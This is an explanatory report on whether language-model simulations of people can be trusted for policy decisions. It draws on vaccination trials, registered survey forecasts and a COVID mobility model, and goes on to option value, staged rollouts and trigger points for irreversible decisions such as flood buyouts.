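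The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. A planner can use these ranges to see which effects most need a trial.

Vivalt's study is the best evidence so far that language models can forecast effects they have not read about, though the sample favors studies that are easy to describe. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the registered plans, and only 1,459 matched a reported result closely enough for the main analysis. Forecasts were usually better when the plan was longer. Most of the studies were randomized trials, which typically treat a limited number of people and leave prices, neighbors and expectations largely as they were. A buyout of a whole district changes all three, so Lucas's argument applies even to a forecast that predicts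 the trial perfectly. Vivalt did not compare direct forecasts with simulated people, so it is unknown whether simulating a population would have improved the forecasts.

### Two vaccination trials

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested simulated people on recorded behavior in two COVID-19 vaccination trials. In one, held in Sweden in 2021, researchers randomly assigned 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 to a control group or one of five treatments. The treatments were a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated, a quiz, a task about arguments for vaccination, a prompt about helping others, and the removal of reminders. National registers showed who got a first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible.

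In February 2022, researchers in rural Ghana assigned each village to one of four short videos. The videos showed unrelated material, a health message, or an offer of either about $3 or about $10 for getting vaccinated within six weeks. District health records confirmed the vaccination status of 3,075 people in 234 villages.

Batistoni and colleagues set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot, the small first sample that a researcher might collect before a full trial. They kept another 20% for a separate test and checked the forecasts on the remaining 60%. The forecasts came from two versions each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3, which anyone can download. Each model was given a description of the trial, the participant and the treatment, and estimated the probability that the person would be vaccinated. The researchers used each model in four ways: as released, after further training (tuning) on 87,680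 records from other vaccination experiments and surveys, after tuning on the pilot, and after tuning on the other studies and then the pilot. Across the two trials, this made 32 combinations, and GPT-4o as released added two more.

Without the pilot, the models were far off. Their vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 72 in Ghana. The payment in Sweden raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the people held back for checking. These are the effects the models predicted, in percentage points:

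| | As released | Tuned on other studies | Tuned on the pilot | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, smaller | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2, larger | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3, smaller | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3, larger | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Tuning on other studies made the models react strongly to the wording of a treatment. Wording accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in the predictions of three of the four models, but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The models could hardly have learned the effect of cash incentives from the tuning records, which contained only two such incentives with recorded behavior. One had raised vaccination by one point, and a labeling error made the other appear to lower it by 14 points.

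GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points for the payment, the same as the published estimate. The larger Qwen3 model came close on all three Ghanaian effects. Both models were trained after the results came out, and nobody outside the companies can search their training data to check whether the results were included. OLMo 2's training data are open, and Batistoni and colleagues found the Swedish paper there. The OLMo 2 models still failed to reproduce its results, so training on a study does not guarantee a correct forecast.

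### Why tuning on the pilot copied the pilot

After tuning on the pilot, the simulated people looked much more like the real ones. For more than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates, chance could explain the difference from the real rate. But the predicted effects stayed close to those in the pilot. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate in the payment group was only 1.6 points above the control group's, and the tuned models predicted a difference of 1.6 to 2.8 points.

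Tuning adjusts a model until its predictions fit the outcomes it is given, and those outcomes combine the real effect with luck. The Swedish pilot had 1,657 people in six groups. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically move the difference between two of them by nearly four percentage points, almost as much as the payment's real effect. Tuning on the pilot alone cannot separate luck from the real effect.

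In Ghana, each treatment had only ten or eleven pilot villages, and most people in a village tended to make the same choice. By chance, the larger payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the villages held back for checking. The models mostly learned which of the named pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which was of little use for other villages. For the smaller payment, the gain was 22.4 points in the pilot and 13.3 in the other villages, while the tuned models predicted 1.8 to 6.6.

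The next table gives the typical error in each trial, in percentage points, calculated by squaring the error for each treatment, averaging, and taking the square root.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Four models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Tuned on other studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Tuned on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Tuned on other studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
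| The pilot's own results, with no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| "No treatment has any effect" | 2.3 | 10.2 |

The forecast of no effect did well in Sweden because four of the five treatments changed the vaccination rate by about two percentage points or less. Its only large error was on the payment. In Ghana it was badly wrong about both payments, but the pilot was so noisy that its results were even less accurate.

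The effects measured in the trials are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of people. The researchers estimate that even a forecast of the true effects could be off by up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The errors of every pilot-tuned model, and of the two forecasts that use no model, fall within those limits. The trials therefore cannot show whether the tuned models learned a little about the treatments or nothing at all. A government would still be wrong to treat the tied forecasts as equally good, since a forecast of no effect would have led Sweden not to offer the payment.

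The tuned models were somewhat better at predicting which Swedes would get vaccinated, because the questionnaire included four questions about attitudes to vaccination. Batistoni and colleagues combined these predictions with real outcomes from the second 20% of the trial, which improved the precision of the estimates as much as adding up to 15% more people, about 250, to that sample. A simple regression on the same four questions did nearly as well. In Ghana, where the models had no such questions, they found no reliable gain.

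Vivalt's results are more encouraging, but the two studies do not contradict each other. Vivalt averaged hundreds of forecasts and so could detect a modest advantage over predicting "no effect", while Batistoni and colleagues had only eight effects to compare. The studies also used different models, and none in the vaccination study dates from late 2026. Nobody has yet run GPT-6 Astra on the two vaccination trials, and its training data may well include reports of both.

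### A difference between two simulated futures

Some simulators let a researcher compare futures directly. SocioVerse2 runs a simulated population step by step and records every action. To test an intervention, the researcher splits the run into two branches. Both replay the same recorded actions up to the split, and then one branch receives the intervention, such as a media campaign at step 5, while the other continues without it. The effect at step t is

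Δ(t) = Y(with) − Y(without)

where Y is any outcome the researcher measures, such as the share of people who support a policy. The two branches have the same people, the same history and the same decision procedure, so within the simulation the intervention explains the difference. No real district can go through the same years twice, which is why the comparison is attractive.

However, it measures how the decision procedure responds, and people may respond differently. Batistoni and colleagues compared the larger OLMo 2 model's predictions for simulated Swedes with and without the payment, and the payment appeared to raise vaccination by 45 percentage points. The comparison isolated the payment's effect on the simulated Swedes, but that effect was almost ten times the real one. Running more branches would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error, which came from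 how the model represents people's reactions to money.

Zhang and colleagues call such differences "simulation-internal contrasts" and write that claims about real effects need outside validation. Their own tests mostly compare levels rather than differences. In one, they forecast a monthly index based on a survey of American manufacturers for 32 months after the model's training data ended. The average error was 0.892 points, against 0.894 for a baseline that repeated the previous month's value. In another, they matched the market shares of car brands in Germany to within half a percentage point, but they had calibrated the simulated shares to the real ones, so the match does not test prediction.

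Their simulation of Chicago comes closer to a policy question. It starts from the 2010 census and moves 15% of the simulated households to random locations, which lowers an index of segregation between Black and white residents from 0.835 to 0.716. As households move over the next 15 steps, the index rises to 0.782. In a smaller test area, segregation fell instead of rising when the researchers removed race from the information given to the language model. Race clearly drives the simulated households' moves, but the pattern they partly rebuild existed in 2010 and may have been in the model's training data. The same software can add a transit station to one branch of the simulation and leave it out of another. To learn whether the difference between the branches would also appear in Chicago, the researchers would have to compare it with what happened around stations that opened.

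## What should a simulation have to show before a decision rests on it?

Tests of a simulation range from checking that the program works to publishing a forecast before the event. Each harder test rules out a kind of error that the easier ones miss. A simulation used only to suggest ideas does not need to pass them all.

### From working code to registered forecasts

The easiest test is whether the program does what its author intended. A modeler can set the buyout offer in the flood district to zero and confirm that no simulated owner sells. Language-model agents follow no written rule, so Zhang and colleagues took ten classic agent-based models of flows, markets, organizations and diffusion, replaced the hand-written rules with a language model's decisions, and checked whether the same group outcomes appeared. Passing such a test shows that the agents can reproduce known dynamics, but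 not that people behave that way, because the classic models are simplifications too.

People who know a place can then judge whether the output looks plausible, and they may spot what the model leaves out, as the university's emergency planners did when they asked the Carnegie Mellon researchers for aisles and volunteers. But believability is weak evidence for a language model, because its training rewards believable text. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 language-model simulations used believability as their main form of validation. According to *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), the usual evidence is a few selected transcripts, with little information on how much the results vary between runs. Asking the simulated owners to explain their decisions adds little, because a model's explanation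 can omit parts of the prompt that changed its answer, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

Fitting past data is a firmer test, but two very different conversion rates fitted the earlier district's 34% equally well. A language model's training data may also include the outcome of the past event. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can recognize an event even after researchers remove the identifying details.

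Modelers can avoid testing a simulation on data it has already seen by predicting data from after the period used to fit it. If the simulation uses a language model, the data must also come from after the end of that model's training data. Some researchers instead tell the model to answer as if it did not know what happened next, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares this instruction with real ignorance and finds that it is no substitute.

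If the later data are survey answers, the gap between what people say and what they do remains, and Li and Ji's climate experiment showed that this gap can be too small in simulated people. Recorded behavior, such as property deeds or phone locations, is therefore a harder test.

A simulation can also predict behavior accurately under present conditions but misjudge the effect of a new measure. To test for this, the modeler has to hold back data on an intervention as well as data from a period of time. In the caseworker example, where 34% of owners sell without help and 40% with it, a simulation might give 29% and 45%. Its average over the two groups would be exactly right, but it would predict that caseworkers add 16 points when they add 6. In the vaccination trials, models tuned on a pilot matched most vaccination rates, but they largely reproduced the pilot's chance differences between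 groups.

The strictest test is a forecast registered before the event. This ensures that the model isn't recalling the outcome, and it stops the modeler from choosing afterwards whichever version came closest. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered forecasts for an annual survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles and earlier answers of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey and had it answer 22 questions that the 2025 survey had not asked. They registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before the new survey began, and later compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

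The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). But the spread of answers differed detectably from the human one on 20 of the 22 questions. About 75% of simulated residents chose "stay in your current home", compared with 30% of real ones, an error that would ruin a buyout forecast.

These were still survey answers, even where the questions asked what people do. Registration can be combined with any of the other tests. The best evidence for the flood district would be a registered forecast of how many owners will have signed by a certain date, with and without a caseworker.

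### Baselines, noise, subgroups and conversion rates

A score means little without a simple forecast to compare it with. Bafna and colleagues' two statistical baselines, built from the 2025 answers, ranked the questions with correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19, so the simulation clearly added something. Vivalt used both a forecast of no effect and the average effect in the other papers as baselines. The average was harder to beat, but GPT-6 Astra's squared error was still about 40% lower. For the flood district, the baselines would be the earlier buyout's 34%, a regression on age and mortgage, and the owners' survey answers multiplied by an ordinary conversion rate.

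Human data are noisy, so even a perfect forecast will miss by some amount. Bafna and colleagues estimated that amount by randomly splitting the 2026 respondents in half and checking how well one half's results predicted the other's. For average answers, the two halves' rankings of the questions had a correlation of 0.98, so the simulation's 0.71 reflects real error. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the correlation between the halves was only 0.35. The simulation's 0.08 on that measure is therefore weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the survey itself ranked those differences unreliably.

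Allowing for noise can also make a forecast look better. Where Vivalt could estimate the sampling error in the published results, subtracting it reduced Astra's squared error from 0.024 to 0.015 and the no-effect baseline's from 0.047 to 0.038. Astra's error fell from half the baseline's to 38% of it.

Results by subgroup matter because errors for different groups can cancel in the total. In Baltimore, the simulation predicted which questions would separate city from county residents about as well as half the human sample did. For most other comparisons, it got the direction of the differences right more often than their size. Some groups, such as the 51 unemployed respondents, are too small to test.

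Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that records for marginalized groups may reflect past discrimination, so a model that matches the records can still misrepresent the people. They want modelers to check simulations of such groups against what members report about their own lives. If that is impossible, the policy record should state prominently that the simulation does not apply to those groups.

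The last requirement is to vary the conversion rate until the decision changes. Suppose the regional government will go ahead only if half the owners sell. If 60% say yes and 10% of the others sell anyway, at least 77% of those who say yes have to follow through. The median in the health studies was 53%, and the highest rate in the four emigration studies was 71%. The government can therefore see, even without knowing the true rate, that its plan relies on unusually reliable owners. In a language-model simulation, the modeler can ask each persona the survey question, simulate its decision separately, and calculate the conversion rate implied by the simulation.

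### The PwC model of the United Arab Emirates

*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, by three researchers at the consulting firm PwC, is a useful test case because it compares a simulation with recorded behavior. The researchers simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements during the COVID-19 pandemic, using ten personas that differed in nationality, occupation and attitude to risk. For each date, they gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite the persona, the date and a score from 0 to 100 for how strict government policy was. The model then gave the probability that the person would do each of six things, such as go to work or use public transit.

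The researchers averaged the ten personas' probabilities and converted each average into a predicted change from normal:

predicted change = α × average probability + β

If α were 80 and β were −60, for example, an average probability of 40% would mean visits to workplaces were 28% below normal. The researchers chose α and β for each category to fit Google's phone-location data from April 2020 to March 2021. They tested the model on ten dates from October 2021 onward, against a machine-learning baseline that used past policy scores and the calendar. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

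| Category | Baseline | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Grocery and pharmacy | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Home | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average of the six | 32.47 | 25.75 |
| Average without workplaces | 24.9 | 29.4 |

The researchers report an improvement of 20.7% over the baseline, but the simulation did worse than the baseline in three of the six categories, and worse overall when workplaces are excluded. A typical error of 70 points is strange on a scale where normal attendance is 0 and an empty office is −100. The researchers credit the language model with understanding that a lockdown means working from home, but they don't explain why the baseline did so badly. A poorly built baseline could account for much of the gain. They also list a second baseline, which repeats the previous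 day's value, but give no score for it.

Calibration contributed the most. Without it, the average error was 78.32, though that figure exaggerates how badly the language model did because the calculation compares probabilities with percentage changes, which are on a different scale. With calibration and a single persona, the error was 32.15, almost the same as the baseline's. Using ten personas cut it to 25.75, so variety helped. No variant put the policy score itself into the conversion formula in place of the personas' answers, which would have shown how much the language model added to a straight line.

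The conversion formula also limits how useful the model is for a new policy. Like the conversion rate for the buyout, α and β turn what simulated people say into what real people do. The researchers could estimate them because they had a year of records from the same population under similar rules, which a government making its first offer would not have.

To show that the model responds sensibly to policy, the researchers changed the strictness score for April 15, 2020. The predicted share of people staying home was 73% at a score of 60, 93% at the actual score of 90, and 95% at 100. They describe the response as bounded and monotonic, meaning that it always moves in the same direction. Almost any model would pass this check, including a straight line sloping upward or a language model that had learned only that stricter lockdowns keep more people home. The check doesn't test the size of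 the response, so a model that predicted a 5-point rise would pass as easily as one that predicted a 40-point rise. The date also falls inside the calibration period, so the match at the actual score doesn't test prediction.

A real test would compare the predicted and recorded changes each time the government tightened or relaxed its rules after October 2021. Even then, a match could come from memorized accounts of what happened. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite came out in 2025, so its training data very probably include accounts of the whole test period, and the prompts gave the date.

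The model fits past data but has a mixed record on later data. Its use of recorded behavior is a strength that most language-model studies lack. Nobody has shown that it predicts the effect of a policy change. It also uses one persona for every Emirati, so it cannot support conclusions about groups. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few personas and dates, and that their policy experiment shows plausibility, not cause and effect.

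### How much should a simulation claim?

Wu and colleagues argue that when simulated people vary too little, researchers should make claims only about qualitative patterns in groups. They write that language models tend to act as an "average persona" because training rewards common responses. In a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 often picked numbers that people favor, such as 33 and 50, but chose less popular numbers much less often than people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared the simulation with human data or published findings. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation.

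Under this rule, planners could use a simulation of the flood district to suggest that sales will cluster by street, but not to estimate the number of sales. Even the qualitative pattern can depend on how much people differ, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in the 1970s with models of crowds. Suppose a street has 100 owners. One will sell regardless, another will sell once one neighbor has sold, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everybody ends up selling. If the average stays the same but the differences between owners shrink to 63% of their size, as narrow as the spread of simulated answers in the data that Ahn and colleagues examined, the most willing owner waits for about 18 neighbors to sell first, so nobody sells.

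Wu and colleagues ask for more validation when a question depends on differences between people, as questions about tipping points do. Of the nine studies in their review that addressed such questions, only four checked both the average and the variation.

Hullman and colleagues set a formal standard for research meant to confirm a finding. They object to the common practice of trusting a simulation in one setting because its results matched human results in a related one. That is safe only if the model did not see the test cases in training and its errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. The caseworker example fails the second condition, because the simulation's estimates were too low without caseworkers and too high with them.

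A language model can be highly accurate and still produce wrong estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time, but a regression that used them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence that a measure works.

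The objection to this standard is that few simulations could meet it. Showing that a model's errors are unrelated to the comparison usually requires the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues accept this, and recommend using a smaller amount of human data to correct the simulation.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

The correction is simple for an average. The modeler simulates everyone, interviews a random sample, and measures how far the simulation was off for the people in the sample:

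estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the simulation predicts that 72% of all 2,000 owners would say yes to the buyout. It predicts 70% for a random sample of 200 owners, but 58% of them say yes when interviewed. The simulation was 12 points too high for the sample, so the estimate for all owners is 72 − 12 = 60%. This is two points higher than the interviews alone would give because the simulation's predictions suggest that the sample included slightly too few willing owners.

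Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, work out how much this helps. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation between people, n interviews become about as precise as

n ÷ (1 − R²)

interviews without the simulation. An R² of 10% makes 200 interviews worth 222. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Predictions from conventional models trained on survey data were worth about 7% to 12% more interviews on average. The best language-model predictions were worth less than 3% more, which would turn 200 interviews into about 206. Hullman and colleagues cite two other studies with gains of up to 13% and 14%.

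Language models help most when a question is new and there are few earlier answers to train on. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health correlated with the real ratings at 0.44. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and needed about 1,000 to match GPT-5-mini. But health ratings were among the easiest answers to predict from facts such as age and income, and opinions were generally harder.

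Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has interviewed enough people to measure the simulation's error might be just as happy with the interviews alone. Most planners probably would be, given gains this small. No standard number of interviews makes the correction safe. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number needed depends on the outcome, the subgroup and how well the sample overlaps with the population, among other things.

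The correction also depends on what the interviews measure. If the 200 owners answer a hypothetical question, the correction gives a better estimate of how many would say yes, but the share of those who would then sell is as uncertain as before. To correct a forecast of sales, the government needs a random sample of owners who have received the real offer and decided.

### When nothing comparable has happened

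Luo and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy tests fail when the simulated event never takes place. Many plans concern such events. Some researchers reply that a simulation can still be useful for exploring. Wu and colleagues think simulations contribute mainly by explaining social patterns and generating hypotheses. They take as their example Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, which showed how simple rules could divide a neighborhood without reproducing any particular neighborhood.

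However, the standard for exploring is not always easier to meet. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* argues that a model can predict well without the right mechanism but needs a plausible one to explore unknown scenarios. If a planner wants to know what happens when the district's school closes, the simulated families have to care about the school for roughly the reasons real families do. Many researchers show that individual agents are believable and then treat the whole simulation as validated, without checking what happens when the agents interact.

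A planner without a comparable event can still test parts of the simulation. The planner can compare how simulated households respond to price with house sales, and use earlier relocation programs to check how many willing households complete the paperwork.

The planner could also list every version of the offer the government would consider. Four prices and three deadlines, each with or without caseworkers, make 24 versions. The planner then picks eight at random, tries them on real owners, and compares the responses with the simulation's. As Hullman and colleagues explain, random selection makes the error on the eight a fair estimate of the error on all 24, even if the model has memorized some of the cases. Eight is a small sample, so the estimate would be rough, and it would cover only the versions on the list.

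The planner can also register forecasts of early signs, such as how many owners ask for an appraisal in the first three months. If the simulation predicts 900 requests and the government receives 300, it learns that something is wrong long before the last sale.

What a simulation has to show then depends on how the government will use it:

| Use | What the simulation should have shown |
|---|---|
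| Finding objections or hazards that people then check | The program works, and people who know the place find the output plausible |
| Choosing which measures or survey questions to try on real people | It ranked earlier or registered cases better than a simple baseline |
| Forecasting the next round of an existing program | It predicted later recorded behavior, in total and by group, better than repeating the last result |
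| Choosing between measures without a trial | It predicted the effects on behavior of measures it had not seen |
| Giving one uptake figure for an offer nobody has made | No test available beforehand is enough, so the planner should report a range and the conversion rate at which the decision changes |

The first two uses remain defensible without a comparable event, because real people or a physical inspection will catch most false alarms. For example, engineers can examine the northwest exit at the university stadium whether or not the simulated crowd was realistic. But if the simulated crowd never jams at a particular gate, that is poor evidence that a real one won't, so a planner should not use an exploratory simulation to declare something safe or to drop an option. Ranking also has limits. Hullman and colleagues describe a set of simulated experiments that got the direction of 10 out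 of 12 effects right, but the misses were among the smaller effects, and many policy measures have small effects.

A government may also forget that a result was exploratory. Luo and colleagues warn that an imperfect output can gain authority once it enters the policy record, and that modelers may eventually calibrate later models against it as if it were data. They want the record to name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The AQuA Book already requires somebody other than the analyst to check the work. Luo and colleagues would go further and take control of validation away from the commissioning body, because it may want a particular answer. They would also give the people the simulation represents a formal way to contest the results.

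## What changes when the decision cannot be undone?

A wrong forecast does more damage when the decision based on it is hard to reverse. Some decisions are easier to reverse. The British government stopped funding Green Deal loans after few households took them, and a worker who doesn't want the pension can opt out. How hard a decision is to reverse depends on how much money and time the reversal takes and what harm remains afterwards.

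If the regional government regrets buying out the flood district, it can rebuild the houses within a few years, but many of the former neighbors will have settled elsewhere. Once a nuclear plant's owner has dismantled the reactor, as happened at Shoreham, reversing the decision means building another. A country that sends refugees home can change its policy in a day, but by then some of them may have been killed or be unable to leave.

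A policy can be expensive to reverse even when it involves no demolition. In 2013 the UK's Ministry of Justice began Transforming Rehabilitation, a reform of the service that supervises offenders in England and Wales. The reform dissolved 35 public probation trusts and gave the supervision of lower-risk offenders to 21 new companies, which eight mainly private suppliers took over in February 2015. According to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), the ministry abandoned some pilots and ended the others early, so it never tested how the new service would work. The charity Clinks (2019) reports that a parliamentary committee found the ministry had rushed to sign the contracts before the 2015 election.

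The companies received much less work than the ministry had forecast. They had expected a combined profit of £269 million, but by March 2018 they were forecasting a loss of £294 million. The ministry first raised its payments, then agreed to end the contracts 14 months early, in December 2020. The audit office put the extra cost at £467 million or more, of which £296 million was for the higher payments and £171 million for ending the contracts. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) wrongly attributes the whole £467 million to early termination. Total payments were still expected to be £2.3 billion, below the £3.7 billion first planned, because the companies had done less work. The government later moved all supervision into a national public service, but it could not simply restore the 35 trusts.

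### What it is worth to wait

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to developing wild land. A government can postpone building in a valley, but it cannot get the wilderness back once it has built, so preservation has an extra value that a comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. According to the OECD, this value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

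Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea for business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that cannot recover the cost of a factory should want more than a small expected profit before building it, because building ends its chance to wait and learn more. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already found that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

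Suppose a government is considering a settlement for people from a flood-prone area. The settlement would cost 100 million and yield benefits of 250 million times the share of people who move. In a survey, 70% say they will move, and the other 30% would not. Taking the answers at face value, the government expects a gain of 250 × 0.7 − 100 = 75 million.

Suppose the conversion rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. At 0.9, 63% of people move and the government gains 57.5 million. At 0.3, only 21% move and it loses 47.5 million. The average is a gain of 5 million, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits still favors building.

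The government could instead run a pilot that costs 5 million and reveals the conversion rate, but delays the settlement and so loses 10% of its benefit. If the rate is 0.9, the government builds and gains 41.75 million. If it is 0.3, the government cancels the project. The expected gain is

0.5 × 41.75 − 5 = 15.9 million,

about three times the gain from building at once. All of the improvement comes from being able to cancel. If the government were going to build whatever the result, the pilot would turn the expected gain of 5 million into a loss of 10.5 million.

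Waiting without a pilot would not help either. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Here nobody learns the conversion rate until some households receive a real offer. A government that simply waited would lose 10% of the benefit and learn nothing about that rate, and the settlement would no longer be worth building.

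The result also depends on how much the government could recover by selling the settlement. If it could sell for about 74 million as soon as it saw that too few people had moved there, building at once would be as good as running the pilot first. A half-empty settlement would probably sell for much less. Building at once would also be the better choice if the delay from running the pilot lost more than about 24% of the benefit.

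### When waiting cannot be undone

In an emergency, a short delay can lose far more than 24% of the benefit. In the earlier evacuation example, 2,600 cars needed 2.6 hours to leave by a road that would flood after three hours. If officials wait an hour for a better forecast before giving the order, about 600 cars will still be there when the road floods. If they give the order now and it turns out to be unnecessary, they can cancel it, and most people will be home within days.

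But an evacuation can also do permanent harm. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, some hospital patients died during or soon after their evacuation. Officials therefore have to compare the harm from an unnecessary order with the harm from a late one, and the better choice for a hospital may differ from the better choice for the streets around it.

If infections double every four days, they more than triple while a government waits a week. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the country should have locked down a week earlier than March 23, 2020, and cites modeling in which England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave. Because infections were rising fast, it is easier to trust that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths than to trust the exact number.

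The inquiry also found that milder restrictions, introduced sooner, might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The government can lift mild restrictions within days, so introducing them early would have kept more choices open than waiting did. One public argument for waiting was the warning by England's chief medical officer in March 2020 that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. In an epidemic, waiting for better evidence about compliance may do more harm than acting on a rough guess and correcting it.

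### What a simulation can still do

A simulation might replace the settlement's pilot at little cost and with no delay. If it forecast correctly three times out of four whether the conversion rate was 0.9 or 0.3, and the government built only when the forecast was 0.9, the expected gain would be 15.6 million, almost the same as with the pilot.

However, the government would need to know that the simulation was right three times out of four, which it could learn only from earlier settlements whose residents had also been surveyed. If it relied on the simulation, it would also have a one-in-eight chance of building a settlement that loses 47.5 million, while with the pilot it could lose at most 5 million. For a language-model simulation, the evidence so far gives little reason to assume 75% accuracy, because the models can link opinions to actions far too closely.

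Before an irreversible step, a simulation is more useful for planning a pilot, such as by suggesting which versions of the offer to try. The settlement breaks even at a conversion rate of 57%, so officials can focus on whether the true rate is higher or lower. Modelers can also use a simulation to set the conditions for later action, or to see which plans still work when the forecast is wrong. In each case, the government can wait for recorded behavior before it commits.

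### Expanding in stages

In a staged rollout, a government introduces a policy to one group or area at a time and uses the results to adjust the next stage. Britain phased in pension enrolment this way, and the settlement could be built in stages too. Suppose the government builds a fifth of it at once, for a fifth of the cost and benefit, and builds the rest only if enough people come. If the delay again reduces the benefit of the rest by 10%, the expected gain is 17.7 million, slightly more than with the pilot, because the first homes are useful even if the rest are never built. But a fifth of a settlement may be too small to support a school or a bus line, and it would then provide less than a fifth of the benefit.

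The UK's Department for Work and Pensions also moved people in stages to Universal Credit, a single benefit that replaces six older ones. It wrote to households on the old benefits and gave them three months to apply, after which the old payments stopped. The National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024) reports that the department initially assumed 3% of households would not move. In a 2022 test with 1,848 claimants, about 10% of the first 499 did not apply. The department then changed the letter and added a second reminder.

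From April 2023 the move to Universal Credit expanded area by area, starting with people who received only tax credits, a benefit mainly for working families and parents. By December, 21% of completed cases had ended without a claim, and the department had raised its assumption for this group to 26%. The final figure was 30%, or about 195,000 households, according to *Evaluation of those invited to move to Universal Credit from tax credits* (2026). Under the original assumption of 3%, it would have been about 20,000.

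The early stages revealed the error when only 14% of the planned moves were complete. But the department did not ask the households that had failed to apply why they hadn't, and it took the small number of complaints as reassurance. Some households had decided that the payment was too small to be worth the trouble, while others wrongly thought they were ineligible. Only 10% of those who missed the deadline had claimed by June 2025. The rest could still apply, but late claimants generally lost their right to a top-up that protected people whose new benefit was lower than the old one. A staged rollout therefore needs someone to find out why people don't respond, and a rule for when to pause.

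### Deciding in advance when to act

A trigger point is a measurement or date, chosen beforehand, at which a government takes the next step. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, uses trigger points in its plan for the Thames Estuary. Every five years it checks indicators such as sea level, the condition of flood defences and the number of homes, and every ten years it updates the plan, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains.

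The Environment Agency expects the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods, to need replacing or upgrading by 2070. It has to choose what to do long before then because planning, approval and construction take decades. Its 2012 plan set a 2050 deadline for choosing. After the first full review, the agency moved this to 2040 and brought forward the upgrade of defences west of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It is keeping every option for the barrier open until the decision, so it does not yet have to commit itself or forecast the whole century correctly.

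Epidemic triggers have to work within days. In May 2020, Austin, Texas, adopted an alert system with four stages of restrictions, which Yang, Sürer and colleagues helped to design and describe in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021). They chose the thresholds by simulation, but actual COVID-19 hospital admissions determined when the stage changed. From October 2020, the recommended thresholds were seven-day averages of 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day, with the strictest measures above 120.

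In 300 simulated runs of the following year, these thresholds gave a 2.7% chance of running out of intensive-care beds and a median of 14 days under the strictest measures. A rule modeled on France's alert system gave a 38% chance of running out. A widely cited American rule based on new infections avoided shortages altogether but required a median of 42 days under the strictest measures.

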